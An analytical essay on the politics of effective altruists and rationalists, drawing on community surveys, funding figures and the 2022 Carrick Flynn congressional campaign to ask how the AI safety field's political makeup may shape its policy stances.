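# The Politics of Effective Altruists and Rationalists and Their Influence on AI Safety Policy

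## How the two communities came to staff AI safety, and how their politics could affect policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. The rationalist community is a looser group of people who study how to reason better and gather around the website LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten, and related blogs and meetups. Both communities took up the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when few academics or politicians would discuss them. They later supplied much of the AI safety field's staff and money. The field consists of researchers, policy staff, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

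Most effective altruists lean left, while rationalists divide between liberals and libertarians, who want a small state and wide personal and economic freedom. Most members of both communities are secular, and very few are conservative. The AI safety field now advises governments, backs bills and spends money on elections, so it matters whether this makeup explains the positions it takes. It might, but the same people also hold unusual beliefs about how dangerous AI is, depend on a few donors and often work for AI companies, and any of these could produce the same positions.

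### Two communities and a field

Many people belong to both communities, and even rationalists find their own community's borders blurry, according to the Wikipedia article *Rationalist community*. But the two groups' aims differ. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, the web programme director of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in EA, writes that effective altruists ask explicitly moral questions, while rationalists care more about sound reasoning and accurate models of the world. The article describes the AI safety community as separate from both, more professional and less inclined to revisit first principles.

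AI safety has no agreed definition. The simplest one covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this does not match how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. People who came to the field through EA or rationalism usually use the term more narrowly, to mean work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scholars and activists in "AI ethics" concentrate instead on harms that AI systems already cause. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, note that commentators often frame the two camps as direct opponents. Many critics in the AI ethics camp argue from the left, so knowing that someone has left-wing sympathies is not enough to predict which harms they will want a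 government to tackle.

### How the people and the money arrived

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer at the centre of the rationalist community, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction led them to join the field. A few established academics helped, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, but most kept their distance. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". The people who cared about it therefore used web forums instead of journals and relied on private donors rather than government science grants.

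Effective altruists ran much of the recruiting for AI safety. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder, surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that respondents gave the most credit to 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques, ranked somewhat lower. Respondents first encountered these ideas at an average age of 20. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40% to 55% of the credit given to EA groups.

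Open Philanthropy mostly invited people to the survey whom it or its advisers already thought promising, so the survey describes people one funder saw as successes. Still, the field drew from a narrow group. If it recruited heavily among students at four elite universities, some of its left lean may come from where it recruited and have little to do with EA's ideas.

The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for much of what these people went on to do. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first AI safety funding to 2015. In 2019, according to the letter, it gave $250,000 to a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The project, whose first cohort had five fellows, became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people per cohort.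 MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Coefficient Giving increased its spending on technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of public figures and best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety as a whole in 2025, more than twice as much as the other ten funders on the list combined. The bulletin forecasts a rise to $1 billion in 2026, although Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. The bulletin also forecasts $250 million in new money from outside EA, from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

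"Recruits" here means people who entered AI safety through effective altruism (EA) or the rationalist community. They are hard to count because many no longer call themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety, partly because a niche label makes it harder to build broad alliances. Other people are joining the field without ever having had contact with EA. The politics of the field can therefore come to differ from those of recruits, though they did not yet differ much when *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found a progressive majority and four conservatives among about 125 researchers.

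### Four routes from political views to policy stances

Political views affect which proposals people think of first, since nobody weighs every possible policy. Someone at ease with regulatory agencies will think early of licences and inspections, a libertarian may think of liability and insurance, and a person who cares equally about foreigners may think of a treaty before an export ban. Someone who fears extinction could support any of these, so politics could decide which they choose. It is harder to infer people's politics from their proposals. The *AI safety funder bulletin* summarises the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as including data-centre certifications, "speed limits", veto committees and off-switches, but also liability laws, which a libertarian could easily support.

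Politics also affects whom people know and trust, and personal connections matter unusually much in this field. Transformer reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has hired from AI companies and from EA-affiliated funding and recruiting organisations. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving mentions in his letter that his wife works at MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising a study by Ahmed and colleagues, lists a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and outsized policy influence for a relatively small group. People in a network like this, with hardly any conservatives in it, hear a conservative official's objections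 late and second-hand. A community's political reputation, fair or not, can also affect who takes part. A commenter on the post *Our current big stupid* gave LessWrong's perceived libertarian bias as one reason that serious policy discussion happens elsewhere.

A third way their politics could affect policy is through the audiences they can persuade. Advocates do best with people whose language they speak, and the allies they can win limit the positions they can usefully take. An atheist who knows no clergy may never try a religious argument, or may try one and get it wrong. The choice of examples also matters. *The soul of EA is in trouble* criticizes BlueDot, a group that runs introductory AI safety courses, because its most digestible reading on AI risk covered discrimination, copyright infringement and worker exploitation before catastrophe. The essay's concern is that students never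 learn about existential risk. A Republican legislative aide might instead notice that most of the opening examples are issues the left already cares about.

Finally, opponents can use a group's politics to discredit its proposals. A contributor to the discussion in *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* compares this to baseball, where a declared Yankees fan who predicts a Yankees win persuades fewer people than someone who merely follows the sport. (FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major EA donor, and its collapse in 2022 damaged the movement's reputation.) If a bill's opponents can tie it to a movement of left-leaning donors, some legislators will discount it without reading it. The field's politics can therefore change an outcome even if they haven't affected anyone's reasoning about AI. Advocates who expect this may also change their positions or allies in advance.

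### What each leaning predicts

If political orientation drives the field's stances, four things should follow.

- A left-leaning field should favour regulation and distrust companies.
- A libertarian field should distrust regulators and state power, including the power a government would need to control AI.
- A cosmopolitan field, one whose members think that people count equally whatever their nationality, should resist racing China.
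- A secular field should have weak ties to religious groups.

The field includes both left-leaning people, who would be expected to favor regulation, and libertarians, who would be expected to oppose it. Anyone who wants to explain the field's stances by its politics can therefore cite the left when it supports a rule and the libertarians when it opposes one. An explanation that fits every result is worth little, so a better test is whether the left-leaning and libertarian members actually take different sides.

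There is some reason to doubt that a community with a strong libertarian wing will oppose strict AI regulation. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a small LessWrong poll from 2025, respondents on the whole preferred a global pause in AI development, either now or soon. It is hard to think of a larger use of state power over a technology. In the parallel EA Forum poll, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, 13% of the 39 votes were for never building artificial general intelligence, 26% for some form of pause now, 21% for a pause at a particular event or threshold, 31% for other regulation, and only 5% for speeding up. Both samples are tiny and self-selected, so I would not rely on the percentages.

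### Rival explanations

Beliefs about existential risk, rather than politics, may explain which AI policies people support. A person who thinks AI may well kill everyone has a reason to want it controlled, whatever their views on tax or trade. The EA Survey gives this some support. *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analysed about 1,850 responses and found that people who rated AI risk a high priority tended to give great weight to the far future and to accept a low chance of success for a large potential benefit. They were also less willing to defer to mainstream experts. Engagement with EA predicted priorities better than any demographic trait did. However, the regressions did not include political views as predictors, so the survey cannot show that beliefs matter more than politics. It also measured which causes people care about rather than which laws they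 want.

Funders' choices may matter more than anyone's convictions. An organisation that gets most of its money from one donor may take positions that fit that donor's strategy. This influence is hard for outsiders to detect, since funders can also choose groups that already agree with them.

Many recruits also work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. An employee who keeps quiet about a bill may therefore do so because of libertarian views or to protect their job.

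Who holds office also matters, because advocates who want a hearing must offer the current government something it can accept. If the field's arguments change within months of an election while its members' politics stay the same, the election explains the change better than their politics. Public opinion may also be part of the explanation. If most voters in both parties want rules for AI, effective altruists' support for such rules does not require an explanation specific to their movement.

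Knowing that most of a field leans left and that most of it supports a bill does not show whether leaning left goes with support. If, hypothetically, 70% of the field leans left and 70% supports the bill, it could be that every left-leaning member supports it and nobody else does. The totals would be the same if everyone outside the left supported the bill and only 57% of the left did, in which case left-leaning members would be less likely to support it. Surveys of a group's politics and advocates' reports of its stances give only the totals.

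Data on individuals would help, but would not be enough to show whether people's politics shape their views on AI. A university group could shape both a student's politics and their view of AI. People might also come to want AI regulated first, and then warm to whichever party offers it. And Berg and colleagues' sample includes only four conservatives, too few to compare reliably with the majority.

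Cases where the explanations predict different things are more informative, such as when people with similar politics have different employers or when the same organisation faces a new president. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* described two camps, one that would race to superintelligence "safely" and one that would not race at all. General political orientation is unlikely to explain this split, because the two camps mostly share it. Each of the nine cases below ends with a short assessment of which explanation fits, and in some cases more than one does.

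## What surveys show about political views

No list of effective altruists, rationalists or AI safety workers exists, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. The available figures come from people who saw a survey link and chose to respond. Conservatives are scarce in all of these surveys, and the shortage is far too large for sampling error to explain. The surveys are weak evidence on finer questions, such as whether either community has moved to the right.

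### Effective altruists

Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to EA, runs the EA Survey every year or two. Its politics question lets respondents pick "left", "center left", "center", "center right", "right", "libertarian" or "other". In 2024, 2,078 people took the survey, and 70% of those who answered the politics question chose "left" or "center left". Another 11.9% chose "center", 7.3% "libertarian" and 4.5% "center right" or "right". Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567 respondents, reported a left-leaning share of 76.6% and a right-leaning share of 2.9%.

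These percentages leave out people who skipped the question. Including them lowers the left-leaning share in 2022 to 63.6%. But about as many people answered this question as answered others at a similar point in the survey, so there is little reason to think that conservatives skipped it to hide their views. A bigger uncertainty is who takes the survey. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged effective altruists often don't, and it has no independent count of the community to check against.

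Since 2014 the "center left" share has grown steadily, while the libertarian share fell and then leveled off. The "left" share dropped between 2022 and 2024. The right-leaning share rose over the same two years, but the sample shrank, so the number of right-leaning people probably did not rise much. There were 79 in 2022. The 2024 share of 4.5% would be 83 people if about 1,850 answered the politics question, roughly as many as answered the one on race.

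One reader of the 2024 survey results suggested that leftists had quit EA over its recent scandals. David Moss of Rethink Priorities tested this by matching respondents across the two surveys using their logins and email addresses.

| Answer in 2022 | Not matched in 2024 | Matched in 2024 | Same answer | Main moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 785 (77%) | 228 | 154 | 61 to "center left" |
| Center left | 788 (73%) | 292 | 246 | 32 to "center", 7 to "left" |
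| Center | 155 (74%) | 54 | 46 | 3 to "center right", 3 to "libertarian" |

Of those who chose "left" in 2022, 77% were missing in 2024, compared with 75% of all those who gave a political label in 2022. A mass departure of leftists should have produced a much larger gap. On its own, this gap would have cut the share choosing "left" by about a tenth, but the share fell by 28.8%.

The fall in "left" respondents fits better with people changing their answers. Of the matched respondents who had chosen "left", 27% moved to "center left", while only 2% of the "center left" moved the other way. Careless answering would have produced similar movement in both directions. Including the eight people who moved into "left" from the center left and the center, the number of matched respondents choosing "left" fell by 29%, from 228 to 162, almost exactly the fall in the survey as a whole.

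A move from "left" to "center left" does not change the left-leaning total, since both labels count towards it. That total fell mainly because 32 people moved from "center left" to "center". Across the three groups in the table, it fell by about 10%, from 520 to 470, compared with a 9% drop in the full survey.

The matched people are only a quarter of the 2022 respondents. The others may have left EA, skipped the survey or typed a different email address, and nobody can tell which. People who come back and log in may also be happier with the movement than those who don't. The table would miss both leftists and conservatives who quit EA in disgust. Right-leaning people were the hardest to match, with 67 of the 79 missing, but the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

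People can also change their answers without changing their opinions. Someone whose views on tax and welfare stayed the same could have stopped calling themselves "left" because the word had come to suggest something else. The rationalists' surveys contain a clear example of how much a label can affect people's answers.

### Rationalists

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users on and off since 2009. The surveys up to 2013, including the 2012 survey of 1,195 people, offered five political labels: libertarian, conservative, liberal, socialist and communist. In 2014 the organisers renamed "socialist" to "social democratic" but kept its description. According to *2014 Survey Results*, about eight percentage points moved from "liberal" to the new label. The balance between the left as a whole, libertarians and conservatives hardly changed, so 2012 is best compared with later years using only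 these broad blocs.

The table below shows results from four of the seven surveys conducted from 2014 to 2024. The last column adds up the responses for all labels usually placed on the left: liberal, social democrat, socialist, communist, green, anarchist and syndicalist.

| Year | Respondents | Liberal | Social democrat | Libertarian | Conservative | All left-wing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
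| 2014 | 1,503 | 27.7% | 38.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% | 67% |
| 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 16.4% | 33.9% | 2% | 55% |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 71% |
| 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 5.0% | 66% |

Libertarians are a much larger group here than in EA, at a quarter or more of respondents in each of these four years. They outnumbered liberals only in 2022. *2022 Survey Results* explains that the organiser had mistakenly let people write in their own labels that year, which probably drew votes away from some of the listed ones. Only 165 people gave a label, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the true libertarian share could have been from 27% to 41%. The conservative share appears to jump from 2023 to 2024 mainly because the 2024 survey was half the size, as the number of conservatives rose only from ten to thirteen.

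Many of the libertarians are not on the right in the usual sense. The 2014 survey repeated the politics question with a longer list of answers, and more people chose "left-libertarian" (192) than "libertarian" (164). The number of conservatives fell from 67 to 23 once people could also choose "moderate" or "neoreactionary". Among Americans registered with a party that year, Democrats outnumbered Republicans 221 to 55. The 2022 survey counted 36 Democrats, but its write-up reports two Republicans in one place and seven in another.

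Distrust of government extends well beyond the libertarians. In 2023, respondents' average agreement that the government "knows well how to balance costs and benefits" was 2.0 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In 2024, 61% wanted power to be more dispersed and 8% wanted it more centralised. Because a community that is two-thirds left-wing by label can still doubt that a regulator will do its job well, it is risky to predict rationalists' views on AI regulation from the label alone.

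Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has a far bigger survey, with nearly 6,000 respondents in 2025. It is less useful than its size suggests, because only 12.7% of those readers called themselves rationalists outright, while another 43.6% answered "sorta". *ACX Survey Results 2025* also explains that Alexander removed some political questions that people might get in trouble for answering honestly before he released the data. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the readers' politics with those of the American public, but the blog used a ten-point scale and the General Social Survey a seven-point one. The post converts one scale to the other by a method it describes as statistically unsound, so the comparison cannot show how far apart the two groups are.

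Some rationalists think their community has moved right, or at least that libertarian sympathies are now easier to assume. Others reply that such sympathies were just as strong ten years ago, and that years of arguing against "wokeness" only made rationalists look more right-wing than they were. The political labels that survey respondents chose support the second view. The share choosing any left-wing label was 67% in 2014 and 66% in 2024. Liberals and social democrats together fell from 67% to 54%, but the 2014 question had no green, anarchist or syndicalist option.

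Answers on specific issues, by contrast, moved to the right, at least on economics. Between 2014 and 2022 the average answer on taxes, where 5 means they should be higher, fell from 3.14 to 2.7, and on the minimum wage from 3.21 to 2.8. Support for feminism and a basic income also fell, while support for open immigration stayed at about 4 out of 5. The falls on taxes and the minimum wage are too large to be chance if both samples were random. However, the 2022 sample had an unusually large share of libertarians. A modest economic shift is possible, but confirming it would require asking the same questions of a larger sample.

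### Researchers who work on AI

These figures do not describe the AI safety field directly. Many effective altruists care mainly about global poverty or animals, and Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) found that less engaged members rated AI risks lower than more engaged members did. Only 24% of LessWrong survey respondents in 2024 unreservedly considered themselves members of the AI alignment community.

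AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed the field more directly in early 2024. This is the survey by Berg and colleagues that found four conservatives among about 125 alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems behave as intended. It also covered about 250 effective altruists who did not do such work. The company recruited both groups through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

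About 55% of the researchers called themselves at least somewhat progressive, compared with about 80% of the other effective altruists. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The researchers resemble LessWrong users more than they resemble effective altruists, which is consistent with how many people came to the field through rationalist writing. However, the researchers were 84% male and mostly under 30, while the effective altruists were 60% male and mostly over 30, so differences in age and gender, rather than community, may explain some of the gap.

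Four conservatives in 125 is 3.2%, but a count that small leaves a wide range of possible values. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small proportions, gives the limits as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.032), n the sample size (125) and z the value for 95% confidence (1.96). The result runs from 1.3% to 7.9%. For the effective altruists, with two conservatives in 250, it runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. The two ranges overlap, so the survey cannot show that conservatives are any more common among alignment researchers than among other effective altruists. It does show that they are rare in both groups, provided that conservatives were about as willing as others to respond. The formula takes no account of that risk.

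AE Studio also measured three sets of moral values. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority and custom, and high on compassion. The researchers leaned towards liberty, which covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to personal wealth, while the effective altruists leaned away from it.

Even so, about two thirds of the researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". AE Studio trained a statistical model to predict each researcher's answer to that question from their personality and values, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to connecting a political value with a position on AI policy, but the ranking of predictors doesn't show whether valuing liberty made researchers more or less likely to support a pause or slowdown. The field leans towards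 liberty and mostly favours a pause or slowdown, so it is not an obvious case of libertarian values blocking regulation. One reader nonetheless concluded that a love of liberty explains why so many researchers do not support PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

The question was imprecise, since someone could want AI development to slow down and still oppose a pause. Support also varied with experience. A respondent who filtered the public data found that about 55% of researchers with a published alignment paper were in favour, compared with about 75% of those without one. The two-thirds figure therefore depends partly on how many newcomers responded.

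The later surveys have not filled this gap, because the EA Survey and the LessWrong census do not report political results separately for people who work on AI safety. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until at least 7 January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month. Rethink Priorities planned its next full EA Survey for 2026. The 2024 figures may therefore already be out of date.

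### What "left" means to the people who choose it

A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* called EA's left-wing skew an artefact, saying that the survey mostly picks up educated urban professionals who call themselves "left" or "center left" to show which group they belong to. The commenter described their actual politics as "technocratic liberalism" and compared them to moderate "Rockefeller" Republicans and centrist New Democrats in the United States, and to the Liberal Democrats in Britain.

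Another commenter asked why, in that case, so many chose "left" when "center left" was available. In 2022, 36.8% chose "left" and 39.8% chose "center left". The later shift towards "center left" makes the description more plausible for 2024 than when it was written. A single question about labels cannot settle the matter, and Moss agreed that more detailed questions about political views would be useful.

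If the description of effective altruists as technocratic liberals is right, they should like the idea of an AI regulator, since technocratic liberals are usually comfortable with expert agencies. But technocratic liberals also don't particularly object to large companies, and many would happily work for one. A left-leaning effective altruist who takes a job at an AI developer is then acting consistently with their politics, unlike someone whose leftism centred on opposition to corporate power.

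Political labels also mean different things in different countries. A Dutch commenter found it strange that American Democrats were described as left, and others have suggested that Scandinavian and American leftists have little in common. Moss answered that results do not differ dramatically across most countries in the data. Among American effective altruists in 2022, 77% were left-leaning and 2.1% right-leaning, close to the figures for the whole sample. In LessWrong's 2023 results, the share of social democrats was larger among Americans than in the whole sample, and the share of libertarians was smaller. Including other countries may therefore make the rationalists who deal with American politics look somewhat more libertarian than they are, but it does not explain the shortage of conservatives.

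### Why there are so few conservatives

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who places himself on the libertarian centre-right, argued in the same discussion that the skew is a serious problem. He wrote that if a movement had so few members of some race or sex, many people would take that as initial evidence of discrimination and want it fixed. Effective altruists work to recruit more women and non-white people, yet they resist applying the same reasoning to the shortage of conservatives. He thought the political imbalance might matter at least as much as the imbalances in race and sex.

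Miller had heard people explain EA's liberal skew by saying that liberals are more altruistic, more open to reason and evidence, less religious, more utilitarian, and more concerned about people outside their own family and nation. He saw some truth in each explanation, but he could also imagine a history in which conservative libertarians, fed up with wasteful government programmes and moral posturing, had founded EA and given it the opposite skew.

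Several commenters preferred a simpler explanation for the leftward lean, that effective altruists are young and well educated. Moss compared the survey with American polls and found that age and education explain only a small part of it. Among the youngest American adults, Democrats outnumber Republicans by about two to one. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 36% are liberal and 27% conservative. Among American effective altruists, the left outnumbers the right by about 37 to one. Elite universities may lean further left than universities in general, but a large share of respondents did not attend an elite university.

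Moss also pointed out that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans have heard of EA. If the pool of potential members has two Democrats for every Republican because it is young, and unequal awareness doubles that ratio, the result is four to one, about a ninth of the imbalance that the survey found. Even this estimate may be too high, because young people may be both more Democratic and more likely to have heard of EA, in which case the calculation counts part of the same effect twice. Many young independents probably lean left, which would shrink the unexplained part of the imbalance, but it would still be large.

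Something must therefore put conservatives off after they encounter EA, or attract liberals much more strongly. A plausible explanation is that conservatives feel less moral concern for distant strangers, since EA's best-known charities help people in poor countries. But American evangelicals already give a great deal to World Vision, a Christian charity that works abroad, and one commenter suggested that they might also fund malaria nets if the nets came with Bible verses. Another doubted that this would ever happen within EA, and thought conservative Christians would need separate institutions built by people who share their outlook. If so, conservatives are put off less by the idea of helping foreigners than by joining a group whose members don't share their outlook. EA's secularism probably adds to their reluctance.

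A political imbalance can also sustain itself, because people like to join groups that include others like them. A movement with almost no conservatives will keep putting them off even if every member is welcoming. There are some hints that members are less welcoming to some political groups than to others. When the 2024 LessWrong census asked which political group was hardest to empathise with, 22 people named conservatives and four named libertarians. But communists and reactionaries were each named more often than conservatives, and finding a group hard to empathise with is not the same as discriminating against it.

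Miller's comparison with race and sex therefore proves less than he suggests. The lopsided membership could be due to discrimination, but it could equally be due to unequal awareness, different moral priorities or newcomers' reluctance to be the only conservative in the room. The cause will remain uncertain until someone tests these explanations. Moss proposed experiments that could help, such as describing EA to conservatives in different ways, or with and without conservative members, and measuring their interest.

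Miller's argument about the consequences of having so few conservatives in the field is stronger than his explanation of the cause, and does not depend on it. He expected conservatives to see relations between countries as more of a contest, to worry more about arms races, and to doubt that regulation or global coordination would work. With hardly any conservatives among them, people in the field are likely to hear these objections late.

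The usual explanations for the skew also fit AI safety worse than they fit EA. One commenter observed that an AI catastrophe would kill a conservative's family and compatriots too, so caring about it requires no special concern for strangers. The same commenter thought conservatives, especially religious ones, might be more suspicious than average of AI and large technology companies. If AI safety recruited people directly through those concerns instead of through EA, its political makeup could be quite different. The Centre for Effective Altruism once asked a commenter known as Larks how it might reach more conservatives, but Larks reported hearing nothing further.

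## Avoiding party politics, and the 2022 Carrick Flynn campaign

Both communities have few conservatives, but for years they did little campaigning for Democrats or anyone else, and many members thought it wiser to stay out of party politics. The first large exception came in 2022, when Carrick Flynn, a researcher with long ties to EA, ran for Congress in Oregon with more than $10 million in support from Sam Bankman-Fried.

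### The case for staying out, and the case against

The best-known statement of the norm is Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). Yudkowsky argued that early humans could die for taking the wrong side in a political dispute, and that people still debate the minimum wage with instincts from that time. He wrote that once people know which side they are on, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like betraying an ally. He gave no evidence for the evolutionary claim, but his advice depends only on the weaker claim that people reason worse about politics than about most other things.

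Yudkowsky advised people making a point about rationality to avoid examples from current politics, though he added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical. He complained about a stock puzzle from AI research, in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. A Republican student might conclude from it that the field did not want them. The norm was therefore partly meant to keep Republicans involved, but later surveys suggest that it did not.

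Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup* gave many rationalists a name for their position. Alexander divided Americans into a Red Tribe and a Blue Tribe, which rarely mix and differ in religion, food and sport as well as in how they vote. He could not think of one creationist among the about 150 people he knew, though polls found that nearly half of Americans were creationists. He placed himself in a smaller "Grey Tribe" of mostly libertarian, atheist, technology-minded people who had split off from the Blue Tribe. The Grey Tribe is not neutral. Alexander argued that people save their strongest dislike for groups close to their own, and admitted that he found the Blue Tribe much easier to criticise than his own.

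Effective altruists had another reason to avoid party fights. They look for neglected problems, where an extra dollar or hour does more because few others are working on them, and many people already work on issues like abortion and taxes. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a post from July 2022, quotes a passage in which the economist Robin Hanson treats party politics as a tug-of-war and recommends pulling the rope sideways, toward changes the parties aren't fighting over. Policy can vary in thousands of ways, but a single left-right dimension explains about 85% of the variation in how members of Congress vote. Most other changes therefore have no organised opponents. This argument works only while few people are paying attention to an issue, and AI has since attracted wide attention.

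Critics reply that staying out of party politics is itself a political choice, because it leaves the distribution of power unchanged. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports a long-standing complaint that the movement avoids structural problems in favour of abstract mathematics. In the article, Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a climate foundation, asked why donors would not help poor communities build economic power. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, had said in 2018 that he would first need an argument that opposing inequality in some particular way was the best thing to do. Effective altruists judge every cause by this standard, but it favours projects whose results are easy to measure, which is rarely true of efforts to shift power.

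In a rationalist objection to the claim about reasoning, a commenter on *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk* pointed out that courts also seek the truth through a contest between two sides, each presenting only the evidence that suits it. Anyone who avoids politics for that reason should also refuse to discuss criminal trials, but rationalists happily discuss them.

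The critics are right that staying out of party politics has consequences, though so does ignoring any other cause. Their objection is strongest against people who need something from the government, such as those who want laws on pandemics or AI. A charity that buys malaria nets can do most of its work without Congress.

### A pandemic candidate in Oregon

Flynn grew up poor in rural Oregon and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He went to Yale Law School, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and wrote about superintelligent AI with Bostrom. In 2020 he moved back to Oregon, and in February 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for the state's new 6th district.

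Flynn did not campaign on AI. VanderHart (2022) reports in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* that Flynn had helped write a pandemic policy that made it into a White House proposal, and was running largely because Congress had dropped the policy from an infrastructure bill. His website gave more prominence to technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. He also criticised Oregon's land-use rules and said that protections for the spotted owl had wrecked his home town's economy.

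Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had been Flynn's boss at Oxford and by then made pandemic-preparedness grants at Open Philanthropy, made the case to effective altruists for donating to Flynn's campaign in *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* (2022). He estimated that $1 million in early donations would save Flynn 250 hours of fundraising and raise his chance of winning by at least two percentage points. At that rate, a certain win would cost $50 million, so he argued that people should donate if they thought Flynn's election would do more good than $50 million in other donations.

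Snyder-Beattie supposed that electing Flynn might add only a one-in-500 chance of eventually passing something like the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan. That is worth $130 million in expected spending, well above the bar. But he conceded in a footnote that diminishing returns could make spending that large up to ten times less valuable per dollar. A tenfold reduction would cut the figure to $13 million, and the donation would then make sense only if Flynn also did a lot of other good in office or had a better chance of passing the plan.

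Individual effective altruists gave roughly $900,000. Bankman-Fried soon spent far more by funding Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which is a US committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Economist's *America’s costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* put his contribution at $10.5 million. The main outside spending that Michigan Public's *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* (2022) reported a week before the vote was:

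| Group | Who was behind it | Candidate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | Bankman-Fried | Flynn | over $10 million |
| House Majority PAC | Allies of House Democratic leaders | Flynn | $939,000 |
| Justice Unites Us | Undisclosed donors | Flynn | $846,000 |
| BOLD PAC | Congressional Hispanic Caucus | Andrea Salinas | nearly $1 million |

### How Oregon reacted

The advertising made Flynn's name familiar before voters knew much about him. Reporters found that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review, and another took him for a Russian bot. A rival, Matt West, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission accusing Flynn of coordinating with the super PAC. Flynn's campaign denied the accusation, and Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried.

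House Majority PAC rarely takes sides in a primary, and its decision to back Flynn angered the other candidates, who were already irritated. Six of them condemned the decision in a joint statement, and Oregon Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". Several rivals were women of colour with long records in public service, and Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner, accused the party's leaders of taking Black voters for granted. Some opponents suspected that the PAC had backed Flynn in exchange for money from Bankman-Fried, but VanderHart found no sign of such a deal in the filings available that April.

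Flynn himself also made mistakes. Several environmental organisations rebuked him for playing down the need to protect the spotted owl and expressing sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that Michigan Public described as extremist. His spokesman said he had misspoken.

Salinas, a state legislator with more than 90 endorsements, won the May primary with about 38% of the vote. Flynn came second among nine candidates with about 19% and offered to support her. She won the seat in November.

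### What effective altruists concluded

Daniel Eth, a researcher at the Oxford institute where Flynn had worked, wrote the most widely discussed post-mortem, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022). He was encouraged that a novice had come second, and guessed that over 30% of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of getting elected to Congress if they committed to a community and practised public speaking. He advised future candidates to hold local office first, build recent ties to the area and vote in every election.

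A county Democratic organiser replied that effective altruists had little idea how the campaign had looked locally. Flynn's website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and voters asked the organiser what Flynn had actually done. He promised to defend reproductive rights without explaining how, at a time when the Supreme Court seemed about to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. By the organiser's count, fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had over 750 contributions from within the state. The organiser thought donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by using the same money to approach Salinas.

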